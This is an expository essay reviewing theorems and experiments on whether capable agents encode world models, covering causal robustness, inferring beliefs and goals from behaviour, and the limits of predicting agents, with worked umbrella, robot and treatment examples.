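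Planning can tolerate many of these errors. In Gomoku, the value estimates stayed accurate for about ten imagined moves after the game ended, and in Go, overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled out when the search averaged them. Longer searches kept improving play in both board games. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, however, play got worse once the search ran to thousands of simulations per move. The pictures may also show more than an ordinary MuZero represents, because Guei and colleagues trained their networks to make the pictures recoverable, and training to win does not do this.

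### Models that cover only some actions

An agent's success can also be narrow because it uses only some of its possible actions. A robot arm can pick up a block that is within reach, but closing its gripper on empty air achieves nothing. The actions that a situation makes possible are its affordances. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) defines affordances using intents, the results an agent expects from its actions. An action is afforded in a state if its real results are close enough to the intended ones.

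They prove that an agent competent at tasks built from afforded actions encodes a partial world model, which gives the transition probabilities for those actions only. The proof applies the bets from the extraction procedure to one afforded action at a time. On each task, the agent's chance of success may fall short of the best possible by up to ζ, and it may break even this limit with probability q. With N tries, the error in a recovered probability satisfies

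P(error ≥ φ + ε) ≤ ρ^(Nε) / (1 − ρ), where φ = ½√((1 + ζ)/(N(1 − ζ))) and ρ = 2√(q(1 − q))

Here ε is any positive margin, and q must be below a half. For 100 tries, ζ = 0.1 and q = 0.01, the chance of an error greater than 0.1 is below 0.5%.

The range of actions is limited, but the agent still has to win these bets, so the theorem doesn't apply to a robot arm that is only good at tidying blocks. Khetarpal and colleagues also assume that the agent's lapses on different tasks are independent. This is doubtful because a robot arm that was wrong about how often a particular block slips would probably lose many bets on that block together.

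Their experiments test a different claim, that partial models make planning easier. A simulated robot arm had to move coloured blocks close together on a table. A language model served as the world model, predicting from a written description how the table would look after each action. For the partial model, the language model first listed the afforded actions, using rules such as "a block can move only if nothing is on top of it", and the search then considered only those actions.

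| Blocks | Measure | Full model | Partial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average reward found by search | 0.0 | 3.75 |
| 3 | Steps to finish the task | more than 10 | 5 |
| 5 | Reward in the simulator | 0.79 | 1.56 |
| 7 | Reward in the simulator | −0.84 | 0.21 |

The figures are averages over only four runs, and the 0.21 for seven blocks has a standard deviation of 0.62. With three blocks and a perfect list of afforded actions, the arm needed only two steps. The experimenters didn't try to recover a model from the robot's choices, so the results are not evidence for the theorem. But they suggest why an agent might do better with a narrow model. With 20 possible actions, there are 160,000 four-action sequences, but only 625 if just 5 of the actions are worth considering.

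### Adding goals one at a time

If an agent's goals determine how much of the world it has to represent, a probe should find more of the world represented in an agent with more goals. In *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, Vakalis (2026) tested this in an artificial world with four slowly changing quantities. Each image contained all four, along with a much more conspicuous distraction. A network learned to reconstruct the images and to predict between one and four independent combinations of the quantities.

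The number of quantities a simple probe could recover matched the number of combinations the network had learned to predict. When the network was trained on a single value, the probe accounted for 10% of the variation in the four quantities, compared with 76.5% when it was trained on all four targets. The information was available to the network, since a simple function could compute the quantities from the images, but training on one value did little to make the network retain it.

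A network can also do well without learning something that would help it slightly. In another of Vakalis's worlds, the network had to predict the next item in a sequence, and a hidden coefficient affected how successive readings were related. Tracking that coefficient would have reduced the prediction loss by only about 0.3%, and the probes found no sign of the coefficient in the network. When Vakalis made the coefficient a target, the network learned it. Vakalis describes this analysis as exploratory.

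However, an agent may learn more than its goals require. Vakalis's network represented the quantities even with a single reward when reconstructing the images was enough to capture them. Letcher and colleagues also found that quite different goals can lead to much the same model. They tested agents in MountainCar, where a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. Agents trained to reach certain positions and agents trained to reach certain velocities had models with nearly identical scores. This makes sense because the car's velocity determines its next position, and the slope at its position affects how its velocity changes.

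## Does coping with changed conditions require knowledge of causes?

So far, the agent's goals have varied while its world stayed the same, but an agent may also have to pursue one goal while its world changes. Suppose an agent carries an umbrella whenever the barometer falls. This works because low air pressure brings rain and also makes the needle fall. If someone pushes the needle down by hand, the reading no longer gives information about rain, so to keep doing well the agent must stop relying on it. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that can cope with enough such changes must have learned which variables in its world affect which others.

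### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable that it directly affects. In the umbrella example, the graph is

needle ← pressure → rain

Suppose the pressure is low on 30% of days. The needle falls on nine in ten of those days and never on others. It rains on 80% of low-pressure days and 10% of the rest. The probability of any combination is then a product with one factor for each variable, which depends only on that variable's direct causes:

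P(pressure, needle, rain) = P(pressure) × P(needle | pressure) × P(rain | pressure)

An intervention changes a variable from outside. Pushing the needle down sets the needle's position with certainty, which replaces its factor and leaves the other two factors unchanged. On an ordinary day, a falling needle means the pressure is low, so the chance of rain is 0.8. If someone has pushed the needle down, the chance of rain is the average over all days, 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31.

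Weather records alone could not have taught an agent this, because the graph needle → pressure → rain, in which the barometer controls the weather, can also fit them perfectly. An agent that relied on that graph would still expect rain with probability 0.8 after the tampering. Richens and Everitt point out that this limits machine learning in general. If the training data don't determine the direction of an arrow, no training method can guarantee good decisions after every such change without further assumptions or data from the changed world.

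### What the theorem assumes and concludes

The agent makes one decision and receives a utility. Suppose getting wet lowers utility by 2 and carrying an umbrella lowers it by 1, so that carrying is right when the chance of rain is above a half. Richens and Everitt make two main assumptions. First, the decision does not affect the variables that determine its utility, just as carrying an umbrella does not change the weather. Second, no single policy is best under every distribution of those variables, because otherwise the agent could cope with any change without knowing anything.

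The agent must handle local interventions, which change a variable's value without reference to any other variable. A local intervention can fix the needle at "falling", for example, or swap "falling" and "steady". Richens and Everitt exclude rules that link variables, such as "make the pressure follow the needle", because such a rule would create a causal loop if the pressure already drives the needle, and the observer doesn't yet know whether it does. The agent must also handle random mixtures of local interventions, where it knows which mixture is in force but not which intervention has been drawn. Finally, it must handle cases where some of its observations are hidden.

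If the agent chooses optimally under all these changes, its policies determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that affect the utility, whether directly, through other variables or through the decision. In this example, those variables are the rain, the pressure and the needle, which matters only because the agent looks at it.

The theorem holds for "almost all" such problems, meaning that the exceptions have probability zero if we draw the probabilities and utilities from any smooth distribution. In one exception, a variable affects the spread of a quantity but not its average, and the utility depends only on the average. Changing that variable does not affect the best decision, so we cannot learn about it from the agent's choices.

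### Finding causes from the point where a decision switches

Suppose an observer who knows the list of variables and the utilities wants to find p, the chance of rain when the pressure is low. They tell the agent that, with probability q, someone will set the pressure low, and that otherwise someone will keep the rain off. They also hide the barometer. The chance of rain is then q × p. The agent leaves the umbrella at home when q is 0 and carries it when q is 1, so its decision must switch somewhere in between. At the switch, the two decisions are equally good, which means that

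q × p = ½, so p = 1/(2q)

The agent switches at q = 0.625, which gives p = 0.8. When the pressure is high, rain is unlikely and the agent leaves the umbrella at home, so the observer mixes high pressure with an intervention that makes it rain for certain. The chance of rain is then qp + (1 − q), and the value of q at which the agent switches gives p = 1 − 1/(2q). The observer repeats both tests with someone holding the needle in each position.

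| Pressure set to | Needle set to | Decision switches at q = | Chance of rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Falling | 0.625 | 0.8 |
| Low | Steady | 0.625 | 0.8 |
| High | Falling | 0.556 | 0.1 |
| High | Steady | 0.556 | 0.1 |

The chance of rain changes with the pressure even when the needle is fixed, so there is an arrow from pressure to rain. There is no arrow from needle to rain, because the needle makes no difference to the chance of rain once the pressure is fixed.

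The observer next works out how likely low pressure is. If nobody interferes with the pressure, the same kind of test gives a 0.31 chance of rain. The observer already knows the chances of rain at low and high pressure, so they can calculate that the probability of low pressure is 0.3. This probability is the same whichever way someone sets the needle, so the needle doesn't affect the pressure.

The needle affects the utility only through the agent's decision, so for the last step the observer lets the agent see the needle. With probability q, someone sets the pressure low and makes it rain. Otherwise, someone pushes the needle down and prevents rain. If b is the chance that low pressure makes the needle fall, an agent that sees the needle fall should carry the umbrella when q × b is greater than 1 − q. The agent switches to carrying the umbrella at q = 0.526, from which the observer calculates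 that b = 0.9.

### Imperfect agents and the converse

Richens and Everitt also allow for some regret. Unlike the failure rate, which is a fraction, regret is the difference between the best possible expected utility and the agent's. If the umbrella agent may have a regret of up to 0.05, it can switch anywhere between q = 0.594 and q = 0.656 in the first test, and the observer's estimate of p will be between 0.76 and 0.84. For small regret, the errors grow in proportion to the regret. The recovered graph contains no false arrows, but it may omit weak ones. If low pressure only raised the chance of rain from 0.78 to 0.80, the observer could not establish from this agent's choices that the arrow exists.

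Richens and Everitt generated 1,000 random problems in which one hidden variable affected another, and tried to recover from a simulated agent's decisions which variable affected the other. They succeeded in about 90% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing, even when they allowed a regret of 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two possible decisions. But they simulated the agent by calculating the best decision from the true probabilities and sometimes replacing it with the other one. Like the first experiment on extraction from goals, this tests whether an observer can recover knowledge that an agent has, not whether agents acquire it.

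They also prove the converse, that anyone with the true causal model can calculate the best policy after any intervention on its variables, for any utility that depends on them. If the model's probabilities are slightly off, the regret is at most proportional to the error. Together, the two theorems imply that learning to cope with all these changes is equivalent to learning the causal model.

### How much the agent has to cope with

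The required family of changes is very large. Mixtures of interventions that fix every variable can produce any joint distribution, so the agent must decide well under all of them, including distributions of variables it never observes. An agent that only has to cope with tampering would need just one extra rule, which is to leave the umbrella at home if someone has touched the barometer. This rule works because the average chance of rain is below a half, and the agent could follow it without knowing anything about pressure. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer changes would still reveal part of the causal model, but they don't prove how much.

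The observer also tells the agent which change has occurred. This is sometimes realistic. In Richens and Everitt's example, a doctor moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment, and has to make good decisions there without first experimenting on them. But *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* objects that real agents have to detect changes through their own senses. One of the theorem's authors replied that coping with unannounced changes is strictly harder. An agent that can cope with them could also cope with announced changes by ignoring the announcement, so the theorem applies to it too.

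The reply is correct, but there may be no such agent. If the umbrella agent sees only a falling needle, it must act the same way whether the pressure has dropped or someone has pushed the needle. Carrying the umbrella is right in the first case and wrong in the second. Whatever it does, even if it chooses at random, its regret will be at least 0.11 either on ordinary days or under tampering. To do better, it needs other evidence, such as a memory of several days when the needle fell and no rain came.

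The memory result of Yamin and colleagues applies to agents in this position, but they can still treat two worlds as the same, however different their dynamics, if some action is nearly the best in both. If the umbrella is light enough, the agent can carry it every day without needing to know whether the barometer works. The result therefore implies less knowledge of causes than Richens and Everitt's theorem does.

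*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes how an agent could use a causal model to handle unannounced changes. The agent treats each possible change as an intervention on the model and updates a joint belief about the state of the world and which change has occurred. When the agent plans over a fixed number of steps, the best achievable value keeps the mathematical form that standard planning methods for partially observable worlds rely on. This result shows that a causal model can help an agent handle such changes, but not that the agent needs one.

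### Decisions that change the world

The assumption that a decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its utility excludes most of what robots do. Richens and Everitt thought it mainly simplified their proofs. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves a version of their result without it.

*Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, a workshop paper on the same result, gives the example of a sprinkler controller that sees what month it is, gains utility if the grass is wet and loses some for using water. Its decision wets the grass, which affects its utility. The observer's procedure is much the same as before, but the agent must be optimal, and the observer must also know beforehand which variables the decision directly affects, what else affects them, and with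 what probabilities. The observer could therefore learn from the controller how the month affects the rain, but would already have to know how the rain and the sprinkler wet the grass.

This gap is substantial because an observer often most wants to know the effects of an agent's own actions. Ceriscioli and Mohan reduce it for tasks with many steps, where the observer needs to know only the effects within the same step as the decision and can recover the effects on the next step.

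### New goals and new conditions

Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent needs strictly more knowledge to cope with new conditions than to cope with new goals. Their argument uses a state with two variables, X and Y, that change together. If X affects Y within a single step, the transition function gives the probability of every combination of the two, but these probabilities are almost always equally consistent with Y affecting X.

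The three-tile robot's damp floor and warning lamp can serve as X and Y. At each step, let their combinations have these probabilities, whatever the robot does:

| | Lamp on | Lamp off |
|---|---|---|
| Floor damp | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Floor dry | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The damp may trigger the lamp, which is on in 80% of damp steps and 20% of dry ones. Or the lamp may be faulty and leak when lit, so that the floor is damp in 80% of steps with the lamp on and 20% of steps with it off. Both explanations produce the same table. If going forward from A works 50% of the time on a damp floor and 90% of the time on a dry one, both also produce the same 0.7 as before.

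A robot with the right transition function can plan for every goal in this world, including goals about the damp and the lamp, without knowing which explanation is true. But suppose someone unscrews the lamp, and the robot can either go forward or take a lift that reaches B with probability 0.75. If the damp triggers the lamp, going forward still works with probability 0.7, so the robot should take the lift. If the lamp causes the damp, the floor is now damp in only 20% of steps, so going forward works with probability 0.82 and is the better choice.

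The difference depends on which changes count as the agent's own actions. If the robot could unscrew the lamp itself, the transition function would include the results of doing so, and a robot that was good at every goal would have to know them. Richens and colleagues accept that a transition function contains some causal information, but leave open how much an agent needs for new goals.

Richens and Everitt's converse implies that an agent that handles all the changes for one task has the knowledge it needs for other tasks only if they depend on the same upstream variables. The umbrella agent can cope with every change in the weather without knowing anything about the tides, so this ability would not prepare it for a goal that depended on them.

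### What would have happened otherwise

Nayebi describes the causal content of the transition function using three levels of question introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. First-level questions are about which things tend to go together. Second-level questions are about what will happen if someone intervenes, and third-level questions are about what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

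One corollary of Nayebi's extraction theorem is that the recovered probabilities can be used to approximately answer second-level questions about the agent's own actions. This requires the transition probabilities to match what happens when someone sets the action from outside. They might not match if, for instance, a driver sent the robot forward mostly on dry days, making "forward" look more reliable than it is. Any such mismatch adds to the error bound. Like Richens and colleagues, Nayebi notes that the recovered probabilities don't generally show how variables affect each other within a step.

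A second corollary is that even a perfectly recovered transition function doesn't generally answer questions at the third level. Suppose the robot has another action, "sprint", which takes it from A to B half the time. It goes forward and slips. Would it have reached B if it had sprinted? The answer depends on how luck affects the two actions. In each of these worlds, going forward succeeds with probability 0.7 and sprinting with probability 0.5:

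| How luck works | Chance that sprinting would have succeeded |
|---|---|
| Any grip good enough for sprinting is good enough for going forward | 0 |
| Each action has its own separate luck | 0.5 |
| Sprinting succeeds whenever the grip is too poor for going forward, and sometimes otherwise | 1 |

The robot can never take both actions at the same moment, so no one could tell these worlds apart from a record of its successes. Answering the question would require a model of the hidden luck and how it affects both actions together. In a world without chance, the transition function is enough, because it gives the exact result of every action, including the ones the robot didn't take.

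An agent can therefore be perfect at all of Nayebi's bets without knowing what its other options would have led to on a particular occasion. This matters for Richens and Everitt's suggestion that causal models extracted from capable agents could support formal definitions of harm and intent. To decide whether an action harmed someone, we often ask how they would have fared without it, and a model of what actions lead to on average may not be enough to answer that.

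## Does success show what an agent believes or how it will act elsewhere?

Suppose the three-tile robot wrongly estimates its chance of getting from A to B as 0.2 instead of 0.7, but otherwise chooses perfectly. Given the choice between "at most 2 successes in ten tries" and "more than 2", it picks "at most 2". That outcome would have a 0.68 chance if the robot's estimate were right, but its real chance is 0.002. The extraction theorem doesn't apply to this robot, because its failure rate on this goal is over 0.99. But its choices still follow a pattern, and an observer might be able to work out its beliefs from them.

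Richens and colleagues set out to recover the true dynamics of the world, not the agent's beliefs about them. They say their theorem doesn't support deeper claims about what the agent knows. An observer needs different assumptions to infer beliefs.

### What coherent choices reveal

Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem is the best-known theorem about inferring beliefs from choices. It assumes that a person's choices are coherent but doesn't require them to succeed. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains, the theorem starts with states of the world, such as rain or no rain, and outcomes, such as a wet walk or a comfortable one. An act assigns an outcome to each state. Going out without an umbrella assigns a wet walk to rain and a very comfortable walk to no rain.

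The person must have preferences over all possible acts, and these must satisfy six axioms. For instance, the preferences must rank all the acts in a consistent order, ignore any state in which two acts have the same outcome, and value an outcome equally whatever state it occurs in. Savage proved that there is then a probability P for each state and a utility u for each outcome such that the person always prefers the act with the higher value of

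U(act) = Σ P(s) × u(outcome of the act in state s)

where the sum runs over all states s. The preferences determine the probabilities uniquely, and they determine the utilities apart from the choice of zero and unit. If someone would rather win a prize when it rains than win the same prize when a coin lands heads, they act as if the chance of rain is above a half.

The theorem shows only that the person acts as if they had these probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* concede that the person's actual beliefs may be different, and that another formula may more accurately describe how they decide. The *Notes* still treat Savage's probabilities as the best explanation of the preferences. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, argue that theorems of this kind can't establish what degrees of belief are.

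Even if we accept the probabilities as beliefs, they needn't reflect anything the agent has learned. Richens and colleagues point out that we may be able to fit a world model and a utility function to a policy that picks actions at random. For example, a robot that tosses a coin to choose between moving forward and back acts as if it believes both actions have the same effects, since every policy would then be optimal, whatever the robot wanted. This false belief fits the robot's behavior perfectly, and the robot could have followed the policy without ever observing its world.

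### Extracting the agent's own model

Richens and colleagues show that a small change to their theorem makes it a theorem about beliefs. They measure the failure rate inside a model M, which is the agent's own, instead of in the real world:

chance of success according to M ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance according to M

The extraction procedure then recovers M, with the same error bounds as before. With 100 tries, the robot that believes the value is 0.2 switches at k = 20, so the observer estimates 0.195. This is a good estimate of what the robot believes, even though it is a poor estimate of how the world works.

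The altered condition is in some ways weaker than Savage's axioms. The observer only needs to see which option the agent chooses, not how it ranks the others, and the agent can be an imperfect planner. But the condition assumes that the agent has a world model and acts largely in line with it, so the result can't be evidence that the model exists.

An observer can partly check for consistency. If the robot plans perfectly with a single stored probability, it should switch only once as k rises, and tests with 10 tries and 100 tries should give compatible estimates. Passing these checks wouldn't show that the model was true. Lu and colleagues offer a general proof that if an agent falls short of some standard on a set of goals, we can construct a false model in which the same policy meets it. The result can't hold for every goal, because a robot that goes back when told to go forward immediately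 fails under any model. But it does apply to the robot that believes the probability is 0.2, whose bad bets would be good ones if that were the true figure.

### World, goal and policy

Richens and colleagues compare extraction with two older problems, planning and inverse reinforcement learning. Extraction uses an agent's policy and goals to work out a world model. Planning uses a world model and a goal to work out a policy, and inverse reinforcement learning uses a world model and a policy to work out the goal.

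| Known | To be found | Name of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| World and goal | Policy | Planning |
| World and policy | Goal | Inverse reinforcement learning |
| Goal and policy | World | Extraction |

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how researchers inferred travellers' goals from 110 million Google Maps trips by estimating how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%. Economists use similar methods to predict how people will respond to policies that have no close precedent, such as a large cut in Denmark's tax on new cars.

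Inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour is never completely certain, because different goals can lead to the same behaviour. Richens and colleagues note that finding the goal generally requires knowing the agent's best policy in several environments, just as finding the transition function requires knowing the agent's policy for several goals.

The difficulty is greater when the observer knows only the policy. A driver who never takes the scenic road may not care about scenery, or may not know that the road exists. Or suppose someone will pay up to £3 to hire an umbrella. If all that matters to them is the fee and the cost of getting wet, then

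chance of rain × cost of getting wet = £3

This person might think that the chance of rain is 0.6 and that getting wet is as bad as losing £5, or that the chance is 0.3 and getting wet is as bad as losing £10. In both cases, they will pay a fee of up to £3. But if a forecast then convinces them that the chance of rain is 0.5, they will pay up to £2.50 in the first case and £5 in the second. Two explanations that fit the same behaviour can therefore lead to different predictions once something changes.

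Savage's theorem avoids this problem by assuming that a prize is worth the same in every state. If the prize is lemonade, someone might choose to receive it if the weather is hot rather than cold, either because they expect heat or because lemonade is better when it's hot. Describing the outcome more fully as "lemonade in hot weather" doesn't fix this, because the theorem requires preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states, including an impossible act that provides lemonade in hot weather when it is cold. Richard Jeffrey's later theory doesn't require such acts, but it allows the same preferences to fit two sets of probabilities that disagree even about which of two events is more likely.

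Extraction avoids the trade-off in a different way, because the observer gives the agent its goals and assumes that it pursues them. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) makes a similar assumption to infer what people believe about how a system responds to their actions. Its method finds the beliefs that make people's actions most likely, given known rewards on a set of training tasks. In principle the method also works when the rewards are unknown, but in the paper's experiments this usually made the correct beliefs too difficult to learn.

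### Agents that may be irrational

So far, we have assumed that the agent pursues its goals reasonably well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide an agent into a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. A planner and reward function are compatible with the agent's behaviour if together they produce its policy.

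They prove that every reward function is compatible with every policy. The proof takes one line, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed policy anyway. If the three-tile robot always goes forward, for example, all of these descriptions fit:

| What the robot wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| To be on C | As well as possible |
| Nothing | Goes forward whatever it wants |
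| To go forward, wherever that leads | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Not to go forward | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| Not to be on C | As badly as possible |

The last description reverses both the planner and the reward in the first. A planner that always does the opposite of what its reward calls for, when given the opposite reward, behaves the same as the original planner in every environment. We therefore can't distinguish the two descriptions by watching the robot in more environments, although knowing that the robot planned well would help.

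Choosing the simplest description of an agent isn't enough to determine what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. With a little extra code to apply the planner to the reward, any such program also produces the policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. The description "goes forward whatever it wants" adds almost nothing to the policy program, so it is always among the simplest. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds only a couple of minus signs, so we can't use simplicity to determine whether an agent wants something or wants to avoid it.

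Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the description of a person we would consider reasonable is much more complicated than these. It would have to specify, for instance, how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine. The conjecture is less convincing for a simple machine, since "wants to be on C and plans well" may be about as short as any description of the robot. The argument about reversed descriptions applies to both machines and people, but it depends on using a reasonable programming language, because one could invent a language that gives any chosen description the shortest program.

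People nevertheless often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which don't come from observing behaviour. Extraction relies on one such assumption, that the agent is trying to reach its stated goals. Without it, the robot that bet on "at most 2 successes" might have had a false belief, a wish to fail or a faulty planner. Similarly, when an agent does badly on a transition, Lu and colleagues make no claim about its model there, because the fault may lie in its planning.

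The result applies to observers who know only the agent's whole policy and its environment. A machine's builders often also know what they rewarded during training, which is evidence about its goals, though a trained agent may still pursue something slightly different.

### Two models, opposite treatments

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, set aside most of these doubts and ask what an observer can still predict. They assume that the agent chooses whatever is best according to its causal model, and that the observer knows the utility the agent is maximizing. They also assume that the agent is grounded, meaning that its model is right about the effects of its decisions in the conditions where the observer has watched the agent. The model only has to describe the agent's behaviour, and need not correspond to any particular part inside the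 agent.

In the main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments for a disease, here called the tablet and the injection. There are five equally common types of patient, but nobody can tell which type a patient is. The observer knows only how often each treatment works at each level of blood pressure. The table shows two models that the AI might have.

| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | What works at usual pressure, both models | What works at high pressure, model 1 | What works at high pressure, model 2 |
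|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Injection | Injection | Injection |
| 2 | Low | Injection | Neither | Tablet |
| 3 | Low | Tablet | Injection | Tablet |
| 4 | High | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | Low | Neither | Injection | Tablet |

Both models predict that, at patients' usual blood pressure, the tablet works for 40% of them and the injection for 60%. An AI with either model therefore chooses the injection, and all its predictions are correct.

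Now suppose every patient also takes a second drug, which keeps their blood pressure at the high level. In model 1, the tablet works for 20% and the injection for 80%, so the AI still chooses the injection. In model 2, the tablet works for 80% and the injection for 40%, so it switches to the tablet. The models differ only on types 2, 3 and 5, whose blood pressure was never high while the observer was watching, so the observer couldn't have told which model the AI has, however long they watched.

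Sometimes the record is enough to rule out a choice. If the AI knows nothing about individual patients before it decides, the observer can be sure that it won't choose the tablet at high pressure if and only if

(share of patients with high pressure and success on the injection) + (share with high pressure and failure on the tablet) > 1

Both are shares of all patients. The condition comes from the case least favourable to the injection, in which the injection fails for everyone whose pressure used to be low and the tablet works for all of them. Model 2 is this case. If the AI would prefer the injection even then, it must prefer it under every model that fits the record. In the example, the shares are 0.4 and 0.2, so their sum is 0.4 short of 1. The corresponding shares for ruling out the injection are 0.2 and 0, so their sum is 0.8 short.

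If the treatments don't affect blood pressure, neither share can be larger than the share of patients who already had high pressure. The observer can therefore rule out a choice only if more than half of the patients already had high pressure. Suppose 90% did, and that the injection succeeds at high pressure in 80% of all patients while the tablet fails at high pressure in 50% of all patients. The two shares then add up to 1.3, so the observer can rule out the tablet.

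Watching the agent in more environments, especially ones that share features with the new one, can narrow the possibilities. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not how, no record of its behaviour can rule out any choice it might make.

They also relax their assumptions. If the AI's beliefs about the observed conditions can be slightly wrong, the shortfalls in the example grow from 0.4 and 0.8 to 0.55 and 0.88. The AI might also have learned to pursue its own notion of health instead of the measured one. If we know nothing about how the two are related, we can't predict anything about its choice. If at least 90% of patients who are healthy by the official measure are also healthy by the AI's, the shortfalls are at most 0.64 and 0.82.

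Richens and Everitt's theorem about changed conditions doesn't solve this problem. The observer wants to find out whether the medical AI copes with changes such as a fixed blood pressure, and the theorem assumes that it already does.

### Beliefs about harm and fairness

Bellot and colleagues use the same approach to study whether an AI believes its decisions are harmful or unfair. They count a decision as harmful to someone who would have been better off under a default alternative. Suppose the AI gives the injection and the default is the tablet. At usual blood pressure, the injection fails for 40% of patients and the tablet works for 40%. The injection harms 40% of patients if these are the same people, and nobody if the two groups don't overlap. An observer who looks only at these success rates can conclude that the AI puts the chance of harm between 0 and 0.4.

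This range can be narrow enough to be useful. If the injection worked for 95% of patients, a grounded AI couldn't believe that it harmed more than 5%.

The observer learns much less about fairness. Bellot and colleagues call a decision fair to someone if its expected utility for them would have been the same had they belonged to another group, such as another race or gender. Suppose utility runs from 0 to 1 and a decision has an average utility of 0.7 for members of one group. The AI might believe that the average would have been anything from 0 to 1 had they belonged to the other group, so the difference could be anywhere from −0.7 to 0.3.

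The range always has a width of 1 and includes zero, so behaviour alone can never show that an AI believes its decisions are unfair in this sense, or that it believes they are close to fair. An observer can measure whether people in the two groups fare differently, but a difference in results doesn't show what the AI believes would have happened to the same person in the other group.

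## Could an agent succeed everywhere with nothing like a model inside?

Richens and colleagues claim that a competent agent's policy encodes a world model, but they don't claim that the agent uses one to plan. Their claim therefore allows for an agent that reaches its goals with nothing inside that most people would call a model. Such an agent might sense whatever it needs when it needs it, or it might have all the right answers stored.

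### Robots that consult the world instead

Rodney Brooks held that the world is its own best model, and he built robots to support the point. His *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) describes a mobile robot made of layers, each of which connects sensors to motors without a central map. The lowest layer steers away from obstacles. The second picks a random heading about every ten seconds. The third looks for distant places and drives towards them, correcting course after the robot swerves around an obstacle. Another robot from the same laboratory, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from people's offices. Its arm started to reach for a can when the wheels stopped turning, without any signal from the part that had lined the robot up with the can. Brooks thought that such machines had no central representation and that observers read one into them.

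This approach works for anything a robot can sense when it needs to know it. It doesn't work for a bet on ten tries, because the robot has to choose its first action before any of the tries has happened, and no sensor on tile A can measure the 0.7. That information must already be in the robot. Richens and colleagues therefore conclude that their theorem removes a main reason for preferring model-free agents, since a general agent has to learn a model anyway. But Brooks was arguing mainly against explicit representations, and a robot could carry the information for these bets without representing it explicitly.

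### A machine that looks up its replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine of this kind that holds a typed conversation with a judge for an hour. Only finitely many conversations can be typed in that time, so a very large team of programmers could in principle list all those in which one side always replies sensibly. To make the replies convincing, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine picks a conversation that begins with all three sentences and types its fourth, and so on.

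Block thinks this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer thought of every clever thing it types. Similarly, someone could play chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves to the other. Critics might object that the intelligence of any designed machine would then belong to its designers. Block replies that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own. Intelligence depends on how a machine produces its behaviour, so even complete knowledge of the behaviour isn't enough to settle whether the machine is intelligent.

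The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami disagrees, arguing in *Behaviorism and Psychologism* that the fault lies in the machine's linguistic behaviour, not in its internal processes. That is a good reply if the conversation can run longer than the machine's table covers, since someone will eventually make a remark for which the table has no entry. It is harder to apply within the hour, because Block stipulates that the machine has a sensible reply to everything said in that time.

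### A table that passes every test in the proof

Block's method also works on the extraction theorem. Suppose a world has 20 states and 5 actions, the size Richens and colleagues used in their experiment, and every goal involves 50 tries. There are 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, each with 51 thresholds, from 0 to 50. The proof therefore uses 2,000 × 51 = 102,000 goals, all of depth 101.

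An agent can pass all of them by storing 102,000 first choices and 400 directions. Each first choice is one bit that determines whether the agent begins with the action for "at most k" or the action for "more than k". Each direction is the action to take in one state to head for another, and there is one for each of the 20 × 20 pairs of states.

Given a goal, the agent reads the bit and takes its first action. After that, it takes the action specified in the goal whenever it is in the specified state, and follows the stored direction in every other state. It doesn't have to count its tries, because nothing it does after the fiftieth affects whether it achieves the goal. Suitable directions always exist, because the agent can get from any state to any other. If the bits are also right, the agent's failure rate is zero on all 102,000 goals.

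An observer can therefore recover every transition probability in this world to within 0.02, even though no part of the agent works out what an action might lead to. If a probability is 0.7, for example, the agent has stored "more than k" for the 35 thresholds from 0 to 34 and "at most k" for the remaining 16, so the observer sees its answer switch at 35.

Suppose the agent faces a slightly different goal. A certain action in state 3 leads to state 4 with probability 0.3 and to state 5 with probability 0.25, and the agent has to bet on whether it will land in either of them more than 20 times in 50 tries. Anyone with the transition function can add the two probabilities, get 0.55 and bet "more than 20". The agent's stored bits contain enough information to do the same, but it has no entry for this goal and cannot add the probabilities.

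The table is consistent with the theorem, since its policy determines the transition function. But it shows how little "contain" means in the title *General agents contain world models*. Richens and colleagues suggest that learning a set of simple tasks could give an agent enough knowledge of the world to generalize, in principle, to any task. The table could generalize this way only if someone else extracted the model from its policy and did the planning.

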